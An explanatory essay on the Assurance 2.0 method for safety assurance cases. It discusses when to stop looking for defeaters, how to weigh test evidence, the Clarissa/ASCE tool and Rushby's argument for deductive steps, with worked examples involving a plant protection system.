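Decision theory already had a rule for when to stop investigating. Under the value-of-information rule, which goes back to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966, people should resolve a doubt only if the answer is worth more than it costs to get. The answer about the logging equipment is worth 0.12, so the team should order an audit of the equipment if it costs 0.05. If the audit costs 0.20, the team should deploy the system without resolving the doubt.

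The indefeasibility criterion is stricter. As long as there is a credible doubt that could change the decision, the case is unfinished, whatever the audit costs. In the other direction the two rules agree. If nothing that people could learn would change what they do, then learning it has no value for the decision, and they should not pay for it. So whenever the criterion, applied to sets of doubts, allows a team to stop, the value-of-information rule does too, but the rule often allows it to stop sooner. (A team that applies the rule to one doubt at a time can also miss the joint effect of small doubts, because each answer seems worthless by itself.)

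The stricter criterion has the practical advantage of needing fewer numbers. To apply the value-of-information rule, the team must know how likely the logging equipment is to have missed failures, and the 3 per cent figure is a guess. If the right figure is 10 per cent, the answer is worth 0.40 and the team should have paid 0.20 for the audit. Under the indefeasibility criterion, the team needs to know only that the doubt is credible and would change the decision if true.

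Both rules depend on who is making the decision. A manufacturer that would bear only part of the losses from an accident might count an unsafe deployment as −19 instead of −99. For this manufacturer, deploying is worth 1 − 20p, which is zero when p is 0.05. Even if the doubt about the logging equipment proved true, the manufacturer would have no reason to withhold the system, so it would not count the doubt as one that could change its decision. The criterion protects the public only if the decision is made by someone who takes the public's losses into account, such as a regulator.

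Rushby considers the objection that a team applying his criterion might spend a lot on potential defeaters that turn out to be harmless. He replies that if a case is truly indefeasible, people can dismiss such defeaters quickly, for reasons already recorded in the case. This is plausible for a finished case, but most of the cost comes earlier, when the team is still working out those reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby concede more in the 2025 report. They write that uncertainty can be reduced at a cost but never eliminated, "so we set some threshold that balances cost and confidence". The decision to stop then depends on cost again, which restores much of the value-of-information rule. They give no general method for setting the threshold, and say that people often set it informally if they state it at all.

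The wording also covers decisions to refuse. Suppose p is 0.02, so that deploying is worth −1 and the regulator refuses. A further test has an even chance of lowering p to 0.002, in which case the regulator would approve. The refusal is not indefeasible, because the test result could change it, and the test is worth 0.4. But no one expects a regulator to run every such test before refusing a system. In practice, the criterion applies only to approval, and those who want to deploy are responsible for finding more evidence.

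### Which doubts are credible?

The criterion covers only credible objections, because otherwise a stubborn reviewer could keep any case open for ever. Rushby calls pointless objections "nuisance" defeaters and sees his criterion as a way of getting rid of them. He argues that a good case has already answered every credible objection, so reviewers who raise one of these again can be shown the answer. He also expects managers to check proposed defeaters for relevance and effectiveness before the team works on them, so that the argument does not fill up with material included just in case.

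But neither he nor Bloomfield defines a credible doubt. For evidence, Rushby uses the word in a fairly precise sense: evidence for a claim is credible when its weight passes some threshold, and the weight depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. There is no matching threshold for doubts. (Even for evidence the threshold has no general value. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes the gap and suggests that the right value depends on the use, for example on how critical the system is for safety.)

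Any sensible probability threshold for calling a doubt credible has to fall as the possible harm rises. Suppose the team ignores every doubt with a probability below 1 per cent. It would then investigate the logging equipment, at 3 per cent, but not a flaw with a probability of 0.12 per cent that would make the system certainly unsafe. Deploying a system with that flaw is worth −99, so finding out about it is worth 0.0012 × 99, or about 0.12. This is about the same as for the logging equipment, so the cut-off excludes one of two equally important doubts. For a joint doubt, the threshold also has to apply to the probability that all the parts are true together.

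Another possible definition is that a doubt is credible if someone can give a specific reason for it, such as a missing calibration record. This would exclude the philosophers' evil genius and the reviewer who always asks for one more audit, but it might exclude too much. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to record a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", which the team must later either dismiss as unwarranted or make more specific. The team therefore decides whether a doubt is credible by investigating it. If managers screen doubts beforehand, as Rushby suggests, an experienced engineer's unease may never be investigated.

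The judgement falls first to the developers, who have the most knowledge and the strongest interest in finishing, and then to the assessors. Rushby admits that the final decision to accept a case is "a purely human judgment". The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can happen when people disagree about which doubts to take seriously. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the engineers had serious concerns about how the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would behave in the cold, but the managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small. The doubt was known and well founded, but the people who made the decision did not find it credible enough.

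New kinds of failure are a harder problem because there is no record for judging how credible they are. Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that people first try to fit an unprecedented event into their old categories, and that disasters happen when they dismiss it as impossible because it doesn't fit. Such a dismissal may be more likely when an assurance case is nearly finished. Rushby expects people to dismiss nuisance defeaters more easily as they become more confident that they have recognised all the real ones. That confidence would also make it easier to dismiss a real defeater that arrived late.

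### A faulty test rig

People should sometimes discount information even when it is credible and true. Suppose the protection system is safe, and a second laboratory has tested it on its own rig. On one demand the system shut the plant down correctly, but a loose cable interrupted the signal, so the rig logged a failure. Nobody on the team has seen the log yet.

It is true that the rig logged a failure. Say that a test programme like this one logs a failure for 1 per cent of safe systems, because of faults in the equipment, and for half of unsafe ones. If the team learned only about the log entry, the probability that the system is unsafe would rise from 0.002 to:

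> (0.002 × 0.5) / (0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

Deploying would then be worth about −8, so the team would rightly withhold the system. If the team also learned about the cable, it could disregard the log entry, return to 0.002 and deploy.

Under the factual reading, this case fails even if nobody ever reads the log, because a truth exists that would change the decision. The log entry is the engineering counterpart of Mrs Grabit's story about the twin. A large project produces thousands of test records, and some are almost certain to be misleading in this way, so a literal ban on decision-changing information would reject many sound cases. Limiting the ban to "credible" information doesn't help, since a failure report from a competent laboratory is highly credible.

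Suppose the factual reading were repaired by requiring only that a decision to deploy still stand once all the facts were known, including the loose cable. The condition would then require no more than that the system be safe, which is the top claim of the case, because someone who knew all the facts would know whether the system was safe and would deploy it if and only if it was. Even a team whose system was safe by pure luck would meet the condition, since its original justification would not have to stand.

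Engineers have to investigate the log entry like any other doubt. If they suspect a false alarm, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to refute the doubt with an argument and evidence, which stay in the file for later readers who have the same worry. A photograph of the loose cable and a repeat of the test on a repaired rig would be a start. Saying that the rig must be wrong because the system is known to be safe would not be enough, although a team that has spent years on the system may find this convincing.

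The refutation can also undermine some of the team's own evidence. As Rushby points out, a flawed way of judging test results can make a correct system fail its tests. It can also let an incorrect system pass. If the makers recorded their 4,600 successes on separate equipment, the loose cable doesn't affect those results, and the original argument stands. If they used the same rig, they have shown that its records are unreliable, and they need to find out whether it could also have logged successes that never happened.

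## How is the criterion applied, step by step?

At an early stage of the protection system's case, the makers have run 3,000 of their 4,600 test demands without a failure and want to claim that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Their first draft has a single argument step, which goes straight from the test report to that claim. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the same kind of draft but use letters instead of numbers, so the figures here are only illustrations.

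If a system fails with probability p on each demand, and one demand does not affect the next, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails once in 1,000 demands, this gives:

> 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A worse system would have an even smaller chance of passing all the tests. Statisticians therefore say that the tests support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The chance that the system is that reliable need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests. The same tests support a weaker claim, a failure probability of at most 2 in 1,000, at more than 99 per cent confidence, because a system that fails twice in 1,000 demands would pass them all only about once in 400 attempts.

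### What the tests measured and what they mean

The single step in the draft takes a fact from the report and also draws a conclusion about the plant. An objection to the step could be to either part, so Bloomfield and Rushby split it into the lower and upper steps of the finished case. They call "the system passed its tests" a measured claim, because it describes what the evidence is, and "the system is reliable" a useful claim, because it describes what the evidence means. The theory of statistical testing connects the two claims.

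Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and it had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. There were 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed the armour. But the count left out the planes that had been lost, so it measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the parts with fewer holes, such as the engines.

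Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds of argument step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks:

- Evidence incorporation leads from a document to a measured claim.
- Substitution replaces a claim with another about a different property or a different description of the system, as in the step from test results to reliability.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "reliable enough" into "fails on no more than one demand in 1,000".
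- Decomposition splits a claim over a list, such as a list of hazards or components.
- Calculation works out a value from other values, such as a plant's failure probability from those of its parts.

Each step in a case must have a written justification. Developers may leave a step inductive while they are still working on it, but Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side-claim, such as "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

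### Weighing the evidence

The measured claim is still too loose. A system that fails on one demand in ten will also pass 3,000 tests if the testers keep going, after about 3,333 attempts. A formula that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952 shows how little weight this evidence has. Let c be the claim and e the evidence:

> weight of e for c = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

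P(e | c) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. The weight is close to 1 for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Almost any system will pass 3,000 tests eventually, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the weight is about 0.

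Bloomfield and Rushby therefore tighten the measured claim to successive demands without a failure, and no other failures. Suppose a good protection system fails about once in 100,000 demands. It would pass 3,000 in a row with probability 0.97, whereas a system that fails more than once in 1,000 demands would have at most a 0.05 probability of doing so. The weight is then at least (0.97 − 0.05) / (0.97 + 0.05), or about 0.90. The weight depends on how reliable the good system is. If that system only just met the claim, the tests could hardly distinguish it from one that only just missed it.

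The makers also need evidence for their test oracle, which they use to judge whether the system responded correctly to each test. They have a report that engineers thoroughly checked the oracle against the previous version of the protection system. In the manifesto's example, the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old check gives no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed ones. If a sound oracle and an unsound one would each have passed the check nine times in ten, the weight is (0.9 − 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.

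Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence has no value. That seems slightly harsh, since the check could have exposed an oracle that was also wrong about the unchanged requirements. If an unsound oracle would have passed half as often as a sound one, the weight would be 0.33, still far less than the weight of the tests.

The measure also helps a team decide what evidence to look for next. Another 100 successful tests would have a weight of only about 0.05, because even a system that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass them 90 per cent of the time. An analysis of the program code might pass 95 per cent of good systems but only 20 per cent of bad ones that had passed the tests, giving it a weight of 0.65. Bloomfield and Rushby derive from probability theory the general rule that new evidence should be surprising, given the evidence already collected, unless the claim is true. Teams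 can often identify worthless evidence by asking whether each probability is low, medium or high, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect them to calculate exact weights in most cases.

### Four defeaters and two responses

Because there is so little evidence for the oracle, a reviewer raises the defeater that it misses half of all failures. If so, when a system fails with probability p, the tests detect a failure with probability only p/2. The 3,000 successes then support p/2 ≤ 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence, so p could be as high as 0.002, twice the bound the tests seemed to support.

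The result could be worse if the oracle misses every failure of one kind. A system that failed only in that way would pass any number of tests, so passing them would put no upper bound on its failure rate.

The reviewer raises three more defeaters:

- The testers may have used the wrong version of the software. The makers can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested program with that of the program they will install.
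- The tests may leave out the sudden rises in temperature that the plant can produce. Records from similar plants would show how common these are.
- The report may omit failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 in a row, so a team that started again after each failure would need about 20 attempts on average to get a perfect run. The complete log would show the other 19.

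In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby add a separate branch to the argument for doubts like these. It contains subclaims that the oracle is sound, that the test procedure is sound and that the testers used the actual software, as well as a side-claim that nothing else threatens the tests. (Supporting that side-claim is a problem of its own.)

The makers can try to refute the doubt about the oracle. They give the oracle recordings of 60 known failures, and it detects them all. An oracle that missed half of all failures would do this about once in a billion billion attempts. But an oracle that missed 1 failure in 20 would still detect all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. To allow for this, the makers would need about 150 more tests. They would also have to show that the recorded failures resemble those the protection system might produce.

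If the oracle detects only 30 of the 60, the defeater is true and the makers must change something. They can change the claim to 2 in 1,000, if the regulator can accept a system that fails that often. They can keep the original claim and run another 3,000 tests with the same oracle. Or they can repair the oracle and use it to judge the recordings of the old tests again. If the repaired oracle finds real failures, they have to change the protection system, and the old tests will no longer count because they were run on a different system.

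Suppose the makers repair the oracle and it finds no failures in the recordings. Their original claim is supported again, and if the remaining 1,600 tests also succeed, they will raise the confidence to 99 per cent. The makers mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it in the file with an explanation. The software can also store the case before and after the change, so a later reader can see why they repaired the oracle.

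The team might describe its uncertainty about the oracle with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Bloomfield and Rushby extend their example this way with a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain quantities that depend on one another. But this raises new doubts about whether the experts' estimates are valid and whether the same experts would give them again. Bloomfield and Rushby call these defeaters "formidable" and think it rarely credible that anyone could provide all the probabilities such a model needs.

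### Arguing that the system is unsafe

In a countercase, a second team would argue that the protection system fails on more than one demand in 1,000. The team might claim that sudden rises in temperature make up 2 per cent of the plant's demands and that the system misses one in ten of them. These misses alone would cause 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 failures per 1,000 demands. If the engineers tested only slow rises, thousands of successes would not rebut this argument. A representative set of 3,000 tests would include about 60 sudden rises, and a system that missed one in ten would pass all 60 only about once in 500 attempts.

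A single strong defeater from the second team can either rebut the top claim or undercut the argument. If the team can show how common sudden rises are and how often the system misses them, it has rebutted the claim. If it can show only that nobody tested the system on sudden rises, it has undercut the argument, and the system may still be reliable. Either result is enough to prevent deployment for the time being.

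A completely independent team might build an argument so different from the makers' that its objections are irrelevant to their case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the second team start from the original case instead. It tries to support the defeaters that the makers believe they have dealt with, and looks for new defeaters to the makers' claims. This keeps the countercase relevant but makes the second team more likely to share the makers' blind spots.

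### True, unsupported and false

Keeping track of all these claims by hand soon becomes difficult. Clarissa/ASCE is software for building and checking Assurance 2.0 cases, developed by Honeywell, Adelard, the University of Texas at Dallas and SRI on the basis of Adelard's earlier ASCE tool. It does not interpret the claims, which people write in ordinary language. It works out their status from the structure of the argument and from what people have told it about each part. Bloomfield and colleagues define three possible values, true, unsupported and false, and rules for passing them up the argument:

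- A measured claim is true if its evidence is present, and an assumption is true if the team has declared and justified it. A claim with nothing below it is unsupported.
- In an ordinary argument step, the upper claim is true if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- If a defeater is false, it has no effect. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it targets is unsupported.

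A defeater that nobody has investigated has nothing below it, so it is unsupported, and so is its target. This applies even to a claim with good evidence, because until someone investigates, nobody knows whether the evidence is as good as it looks. When the reviewer first questions the oracle, the subclaim that the oracle is sound becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The top claim does not become false, because doubt about the oracle is not evidence that the protection system fails.

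False values do not pass upwards either. An argument step establishes only that a claim is true if its subclaims are true, so it would be a fallacy to infer that the claim is false because a subclaim is false. Suppose the log shows one failure in the 3,000 tests, which makes the subclaim that there were none false. A system that fails only once in 10,000 demands still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. The top claim could therefore still be true, and the software should mark it as unsupported rather than false.

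A claim becomes false only when there is direct evidence against it or when an "exact" defeater, which asserts the claim's precise opposite, is true. The countercase could serve as an exact defeater if the second team established that the system fails more than once in 1,000 demands. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in May 2024, the software did not yet support this reasoning about false claims.

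The software treats doubts cautiously, but it assumes that every argument step is sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. The version that Bloomfield and Rushby described in 2022 let people mark a step once they had judged it sound. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues explained that they preferred defeaters to such check marks because a defeater can also record why a step is unsound. This is useful, but a step that three experts have examined and approved can now look the same as one that nobody has read. A team that wants to know whether it has looked hard enough would need to record successful checks as well as doubts.

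### Which risks may remain?

The makers can accept a defeater as a residual doubt if its risk (its likelihood combined with its worst consequences) is small enough. The software then treats the defeater as false, and the top claim can be true again. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the makers must justify ignoring the defeater.

In 2024 they sorted the risks into four categories. Suppose the oracle could not read some of the 4,600 test records, so an engineer judged them by hand, and each of those records has a one in 1,000 chance of hiding a failure. A single hidden failure would matter, because the tests would then support only a failure rate of at most 1.4 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence. Suppose also that the team's threshold for concern is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden failure.

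- A significant risk is above the threshold by itself, such as a serious possibility that the oracle misses half of all failures. The team must eliminate or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold by itself, but many of them together could exceed it. Each record that the engineer judged by hand is a minor risk.
- A manageable risk is a group of minor risks that stays below the threshold in total. Three such records have a 0.3 per cent chance of hiding a failure and are manageable. A hundred have a chance of almost 10 per cent and are not.
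- A negligible risk stays below the threshold even when there are many like it, such as misspelt labels in the report.

At the end, only negligible risks and minor risks that are manageable as a group may remain. Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page summary of October 2024 is stricter and requires eliminating all but negligible risks. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. In their 2022 report, they gave program-checking tool warnings that people must review by hand as a possible example of a negligible risk, but in 2024 they used the same warnings as an example of a minor risk.

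Some doubts fit none of these categories. If someone suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, not just poorly explained, Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to investigate and remove the doubt, because correcting the step could change other parts of the argument.

### When may the team stop?

The team can't rely on a confidence threshold for the top claim to decide when to stop, because calculated confidence can rise when the argument gets weaker. Clarissa/ASCE can calculate this confidence, for example, by multiplying the confidence in all the claims and assumptions at the bottom of the argument. With five of these at 0.99, the result is 0.951. If the team deletes one, the result rises to 0.961, although the argument is now weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem. They calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound, and use it to compare arguments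 and decide where more work is needed. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that all of them could give implausible results.

Under the Assurance 2.0 procedure, the team and its assessors may stop when the case meets all the conditions in this table.

| Condition for stopping | What software can check | What people must judge |
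|---|---|---|
| The argument is complete | Whether the parts connect and every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted risk | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| The subclaims of each step guarantee the claim above | Whether anyone has attached a defeater or left a side-claim unsupported | Whether the justification is convincing |
| The evidence is strong enough | Whether the evidence is present, and its weight once people have estimated the probabilities | Whether the estimates are right and the weight is sufficient |
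| The team has refuted or accepted every recorded defeater | Which defeaters are still active | Whether the refutations are correct |
| The remaining risks are small enough | How many risks there are in each category | The category of each risk, the threshold and the combined effect |
| No credible doubt remains that could change the decision | Nothing beyond the recorded doubts | Whether the search was good enough |

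The assessors then write their sentencing statement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it should explain how they actively looked for doubts and what evidence could prove their judgement wrong. Later readers can then check specifics, such as whether anyone looked for a failure during a sudden rise in temperature.

Published examples offer little guidance on the last condition in the table. The manifesto's example never meets it. Some of the example's claims have no evidence, and its final version includes a placeholder for "other doubts" because Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure they have listed them all. In 2024 they cited the Hardens case study, an Adelard draft report from that April, as a small but realistic application of the method and its software, and wrote that others were in development. They also cited a successful use of eliminative argumentation on the system that protects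 CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They did not explain how either team decided it could stop looking for defeaters.

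## Can an argument show that no doubt has been left out?

Software cannot check that no credible doubt remains, but Bloomfield and Rushby try to build part of this condition into the argument itself. They want every step above the evidence in a finished case to be deductive, so that the subclaims guarantee the claim. Such a step leaves no room for further doubt about the reasoning, because anything that made the claim false would also make one of the subclaims false.

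### The missing premise

Rushby's case for this requirement starts from what is wrong with an inductive step from subclaims p₁ to pₙ to a claim c:

> p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

He assumes that any reasonable step of this kind is almost deductive, so that some further premise a would close the gap:

> a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

The team may have to adjust the other subclaims if they conflict with a. It could instead leave the subclaims unchanged and weaken the conclusion to "c, or a is false", which is logically equivalent to adding a as a premise. If nobody can think of such a premise, the original step is a fallacy. If there is one, the step can fail when a is false, because the subclaims may all be true and c still false. A team that calls its step inductive therefore admits that there may be an undercutting defeater without saying what it is.

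Rushby also concludes that nobody can estimate how much doubt such a step leaves. If the team knew anything about a, leaving it out of the argument would be irresponsible. Since the team has left a out, they must know nothing about it, including how likely it is to be false.

The first part of this reasoning proves less than it seems to, because adding a suitable premise can make any step deductive. Suppose someone argues that the protection system is reliable because its cabinet is blue. Adding "if the cabinet is blue, the system is reliable" makes the step deductive but doesn't improve the argument. The requirement is useful only if people can check the added premise and must support it.

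The second part is too general. When the makers of the protection system infer a failure rate of one in 1,000 from 4,600 successful tests, the gap is that the run of successes may have been a fluke. Everyone knows about this gap, and its size can be calculated statistically. Rushby can handle this case by treating it as a matter of weighing evidence or by including the confidence level in the claim. His conclusion does hold for gaps that exist because nobody has thought of something, which matter most for the indefeasibility criterion.

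### Lists that people can complete

Many argument steps split a claim over the items in a list, and some of these lists can be shown to be complete. In one of Rushby's examples, a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds. It has three subsystems, which take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The total is at most 9 milliseconds, so the system is fast enough if it has no other subsystems and if passing work between the three takes no more than the remaining millisecond. The design documents can settle the first condition, because the engineers decided what the subsystems would be.

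When an argument infers a property of a whole from its parts, the side-claim has to establish both that no part is missing and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. If no component of a program can cause a certain kind of run-time error, it may follow that the whole program cannot. But showing that every part of an aeroplane is safe is not enough to show that the aeroplane is safe.

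Hazards are different because no design document lists them all. Engineers have to discover them, and they can overlook one.

### Adding "these are the only hazards"

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, gives a small example of a control system with three identified hazards. The engineers have eliminated the first and support this with formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the system. For the other two they use fault trees, which trace how component failures could combine to cause an accident. The fault trees put the probability of the second hazard, a catastrophic one, below one in a million per year, and that of the third below one in 1,000 per year. Both are within the limits the engineers have accepted.

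The conclusion that the engineers have dealt with all hazards doesn't follow from this, because there could be a fourth. The step becomes deductive once they add a side-claim:

- The engineers have eliminated hazard 1.
- They have sufficiently reduced the risk from hazard 2.
- They have sufficiently reduced the risk from hazard 3.
- Side-claim: hazards 1, 2 and 3 are the only hazards.
- Therefore, they have eliminated every hazard or sufficiently reduced its risk.

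If there is a fourth hazard, the reasoning is still correct but the side-claim is false. Rushby insists this is "not a trick", because doubts are now about the evidence for the side-claim. Reviewers can ask which method of hazard analysis the engineers used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past.

This is an improvement because the argument now addresses the doubt explicitly, and someone has to defend the claim that the list is complete. A reviewer who notices that nobody analysed maintenance work can challenge that claim. If the challenge succeeds, the top claim loses its support.

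Rushby also expects a psychological benefit. Authors who use an inductive step tell reviewers that a claim holds under certain conditions but that there may be others, while authors who use a deductive step declare that these are all the conditions, and "this is where we make our stand". He thinks this declaration alerts reviewers and makes the authors justify themselves more carefully. That is plausible, but he offers no study of how reviewers behave, and a confident statement that the list is complete could reassure them instead.

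Writing the argument in a formal language can expose some omissions. When Rushby translated the control-system example for a theorem prover, he found that a paragraph about the quality of the software development had no clear connection to the rest of the case. Presumably the paragraph was meant to support an assumption in the fault trees that the software rarely failed, but the text didn't say so. The translation exposed this missing connection, but it could not have exposed a fourth hazard, because the prover would accept the argument with three hazards, or with only two, as long as the side-claim listed the same ones.

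He also proposed giving each premise a switch that reviewers can use to suspend it. Every switch is off at first, so the premises count as true until someone objects. A reviewer who suspends the side-claim "these are the only hazards" will see that the top claim no longer follows, but will still have to find out whether the side-claim is true.

### How much doubt is left?

The side-claim does not show how likely it is that the engineers have missed a hazard. Rushby distinguishes two ways in which evidence can fail, and the distinction makes this difficulty clearer. "Graduated" defeat is a matter of degree, such as too few tests or too few hours of review, and the team can do more. "Noetic" defeat means that something is wrong or missing altogether, for example when engineers have tested a different version of the software from the one they will install. Rushby wants teams to manage graduated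 defeat and eliminate noetic defeat.

Most evidence that no hazard has been overlooked is a matter of degree, such as how many hours the analysts spent and how well their method has worked in the past. But an overlooked hazard is missing from the analysis altogether, and more hours will help only if the analysts would spend them looking where it was missed.

The formula for weighing evidence shows why a good report may count for little. Suppose that if the list is complete, there is a 95 per cent chance that a competent team will report that it followed the method and found only these three hazards. If a hazard is missing, the chance of the same report may still be 90 per cent, since a team that has overlooked a hazard doesn't know it. The weight of the report is then:

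> (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

A second team working separately could provide better evidence. Say that it would find nothing new 95 per cent of the time if the list were complete, but only 40 per cent of the time if it were not. If it finds nothing, the weight is (0.95 − 0.40) / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41. But the figure of 40 per cent is a guess about how often the second team would also miss what the first team missed. Past projects can help with this estimate only where someone eventually found the missing hazard. (The record of hazard analysis in practice is a separate question, and so is whether the evidence for the side-claim needs a completeness claim of its own.)

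### Separate arguments for confidence

Not everyone thinks that doubts about completeness belong in the main argument. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues looked at "confidence claims", such as a statement that the analysts were experienced, which give people more reason to trust an argument without closing its gaps. By Rushby's account, they found that people tend to include such claims just in case, which makes arguments long and hard to follow.

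Their solution was to write two arguments. The main one, the safety argument, explains how the engineers have dealt with the hazards. The other gives reasons to trust the safety argument, and markers on the diagram show which parts it supports. Readers can then follow the safety argument without reading about the analysts' qualifications at every step.

The markers can go in three places, and Rushby accepts only one of them:

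- On a link to evidence, he agrees that further information can make the evidence more convincing.
- On an argument step, he thinks the marker is unnecessary, because the step's written justification should already explain why the claim follows.
- On a link to the context of a claim, he also sees no use for it. He adopts a proposal by Patrick Graydon that context should only explain what terms mean, and a definition cannot be right or wrong.

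His objection to the third kind doesn't fit the control-system example, where the list of hazards is part of the context and can be wrong. Under Graydon's proposal, the engineers would have to move the list out of the context before anyone could challenge it, whereas the scheme of Hawkins and colleagues would let them leave it there and attach an argument that it is complete.

Rushby's more serious complaint is that the separate arguments make a case easier to read but don't help anyone judge how much the confidence claims add. There is no point at which a team has enough of these claims. With a deductive step, reviewers at least know they have to decide whether the subclaims imply the claim.

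For the hazard list, both approaches would probably use the same evidence, but they differ in what happens when that evidence is poor. If the completeness of the list is a side-claim, the top claim has no support until the side-claim does, whereas if completeness is argued separately, a reader can follow the safety argument to its conclusion without encountering the problem. The side-claim is therefore the safer choice for deciding when to stop, even if it makes the main argument longer.

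### Can real arguments be deductive?

Rushby "emphatically" rejects the view that assurance arguments cannot be deductive because systems are too complex and too much about them is uncertain. He attributes this view to Cassano and colleagues and to Chechik and colleagues. He replies that the purpose of an assurance case is to manage complexity and uncertainty, and that his method does this by confining the uncertainty to the steps from evidence to claims.

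A more practical objection is that subclaims strong enough to guarantee a conclusion may be hard to support, so a team might do better with weaker subclaims and good evidence. Rushby considers neither option satisfactory. He says that if the engineers cannot find a better argument for the system, they should change its design. This is easier for a system still being designed than for a reactor that has been running for 20 years. In the same report, he calls his demand for deductive steps "a radical proposal" and leaves open whether it is feasible.

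Less critical software is also awkward for Rushby's account. Michael Holloway reconstructed the assurance case implicit in the aviation guidelines DO-178C, using a separate confidence argument. For the three most critical levels of software, the guidelines require engineers to write detailed low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. For the next level down, engineers can go straight from the high-level requirements to the code. The reason seems to be that two small steps are more convincing than one large one. But if a step is either deductive or not, it is hard to explain how a large step can be acceptable and still be less convincing. Rushby admits that some of Holloway's reconstruction is difficult to reconcile with his own account. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that the weakness of the large step would show up as difficulty in justifying its side-claim.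 But then the side-claim has to be more or less convincing, which moves the matter of degree from the step to the side-claim without removing it.

Philosophers have raised a similar problem about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless it is partly encased in something rigid or someone is hammering one end flat. The list of exceptions has no obvious end. Carl Hempel thought this was a real difficulty for understanding and testing scientific theories, but John Earman and colleagues disagreed. Rushby treats it as another case of the hazard problem and gives the same answer, which is to state that the listed conditions are sufficient and provide evidence for that claim. He concedes that some philosophers would call this hubris, and that in the abstract they would be right.

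The philosopher Trudy Govier objected to reading everyday arguments as attempts at deductive proof because she thought this misrepresented how people argue informally. Her critical name for it was "natural language deductivism", a label Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted "with pride". They reply that they are setting a standard for assurance cases, not describing informal argument in general.

This is a good reply to that objection. Someone interpreting a stranger's argument may attribute a premise to it that the stranger never had in mind, but people who write an assurance case can state the premise themselves and take responsibility for it. The blue cabinet example is still a problem, because they can also write a premise that merely restates the step they were supposed to justify. Only a reviewer who understands the subject can tell such a premise from one that justifies the step.

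The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Rushby writes that "From a strict viewpoint, all assurance cases must be inductive", because people are not omniscient. He claims only to have moved the uncertainty into the evidence, where people can reason about it using probability. A deductive argument in his sense can therefore have a false conclusion, for example if its authors wrongly believed their list was complete.

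### Why calculated confidence can rise when something is missing

If the doubt about completeness is now a matter of evidence, it may seem that a calculation of confidence should reveal it. But the product that Bloomfield and Rushby calculate goes up when someone deletes claims, and in a larger case the rise can be considerable. With 20 independent claims at 0.99, deleting five has this effect:

> 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82
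>
> 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

The arithmetic is correct, because 15 claims are more likely to all be true than 20. But the probability covers only the claims still in the argument, and the deleted claims may have been necessary.

Other ways of combining the figures have the same weakness. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which gives 0.80 for 20 claims and 0.85 for 15. Rushby also considers taking the lowest figure, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest claim. This gives 0.99 in both cases. If one claim had been at 0.90, deleting it would have raised the result to 0.99, so a team could improve its score by removing its worst evidence.

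Bloomfield and Rushby answer that cutting part of an argument leaves the step above it no longer deductive, unless that part was redundant. The team must then repair the argument before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods Graydon and Holloway examined went wrong because they combined judging an argument's soundness with judging the strength of confidence in it. As of 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby had not tried their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise calls it a key strength of Assurance 2.0 that people must judge soundness first, and recommends its calculations only for a rough analysis.

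The answer works well when the missing part was once in the file. Suppose each of the 20 claims addresses one hazard, and a manager deletes five claims to save money. The side-claim still lists all 20 hazards, so a reviewer can see that the remaining 15 claims don't cover them. The reviewer has to read the claims to notice this, because Clarissa/ASCE doesn't interpret their wording.

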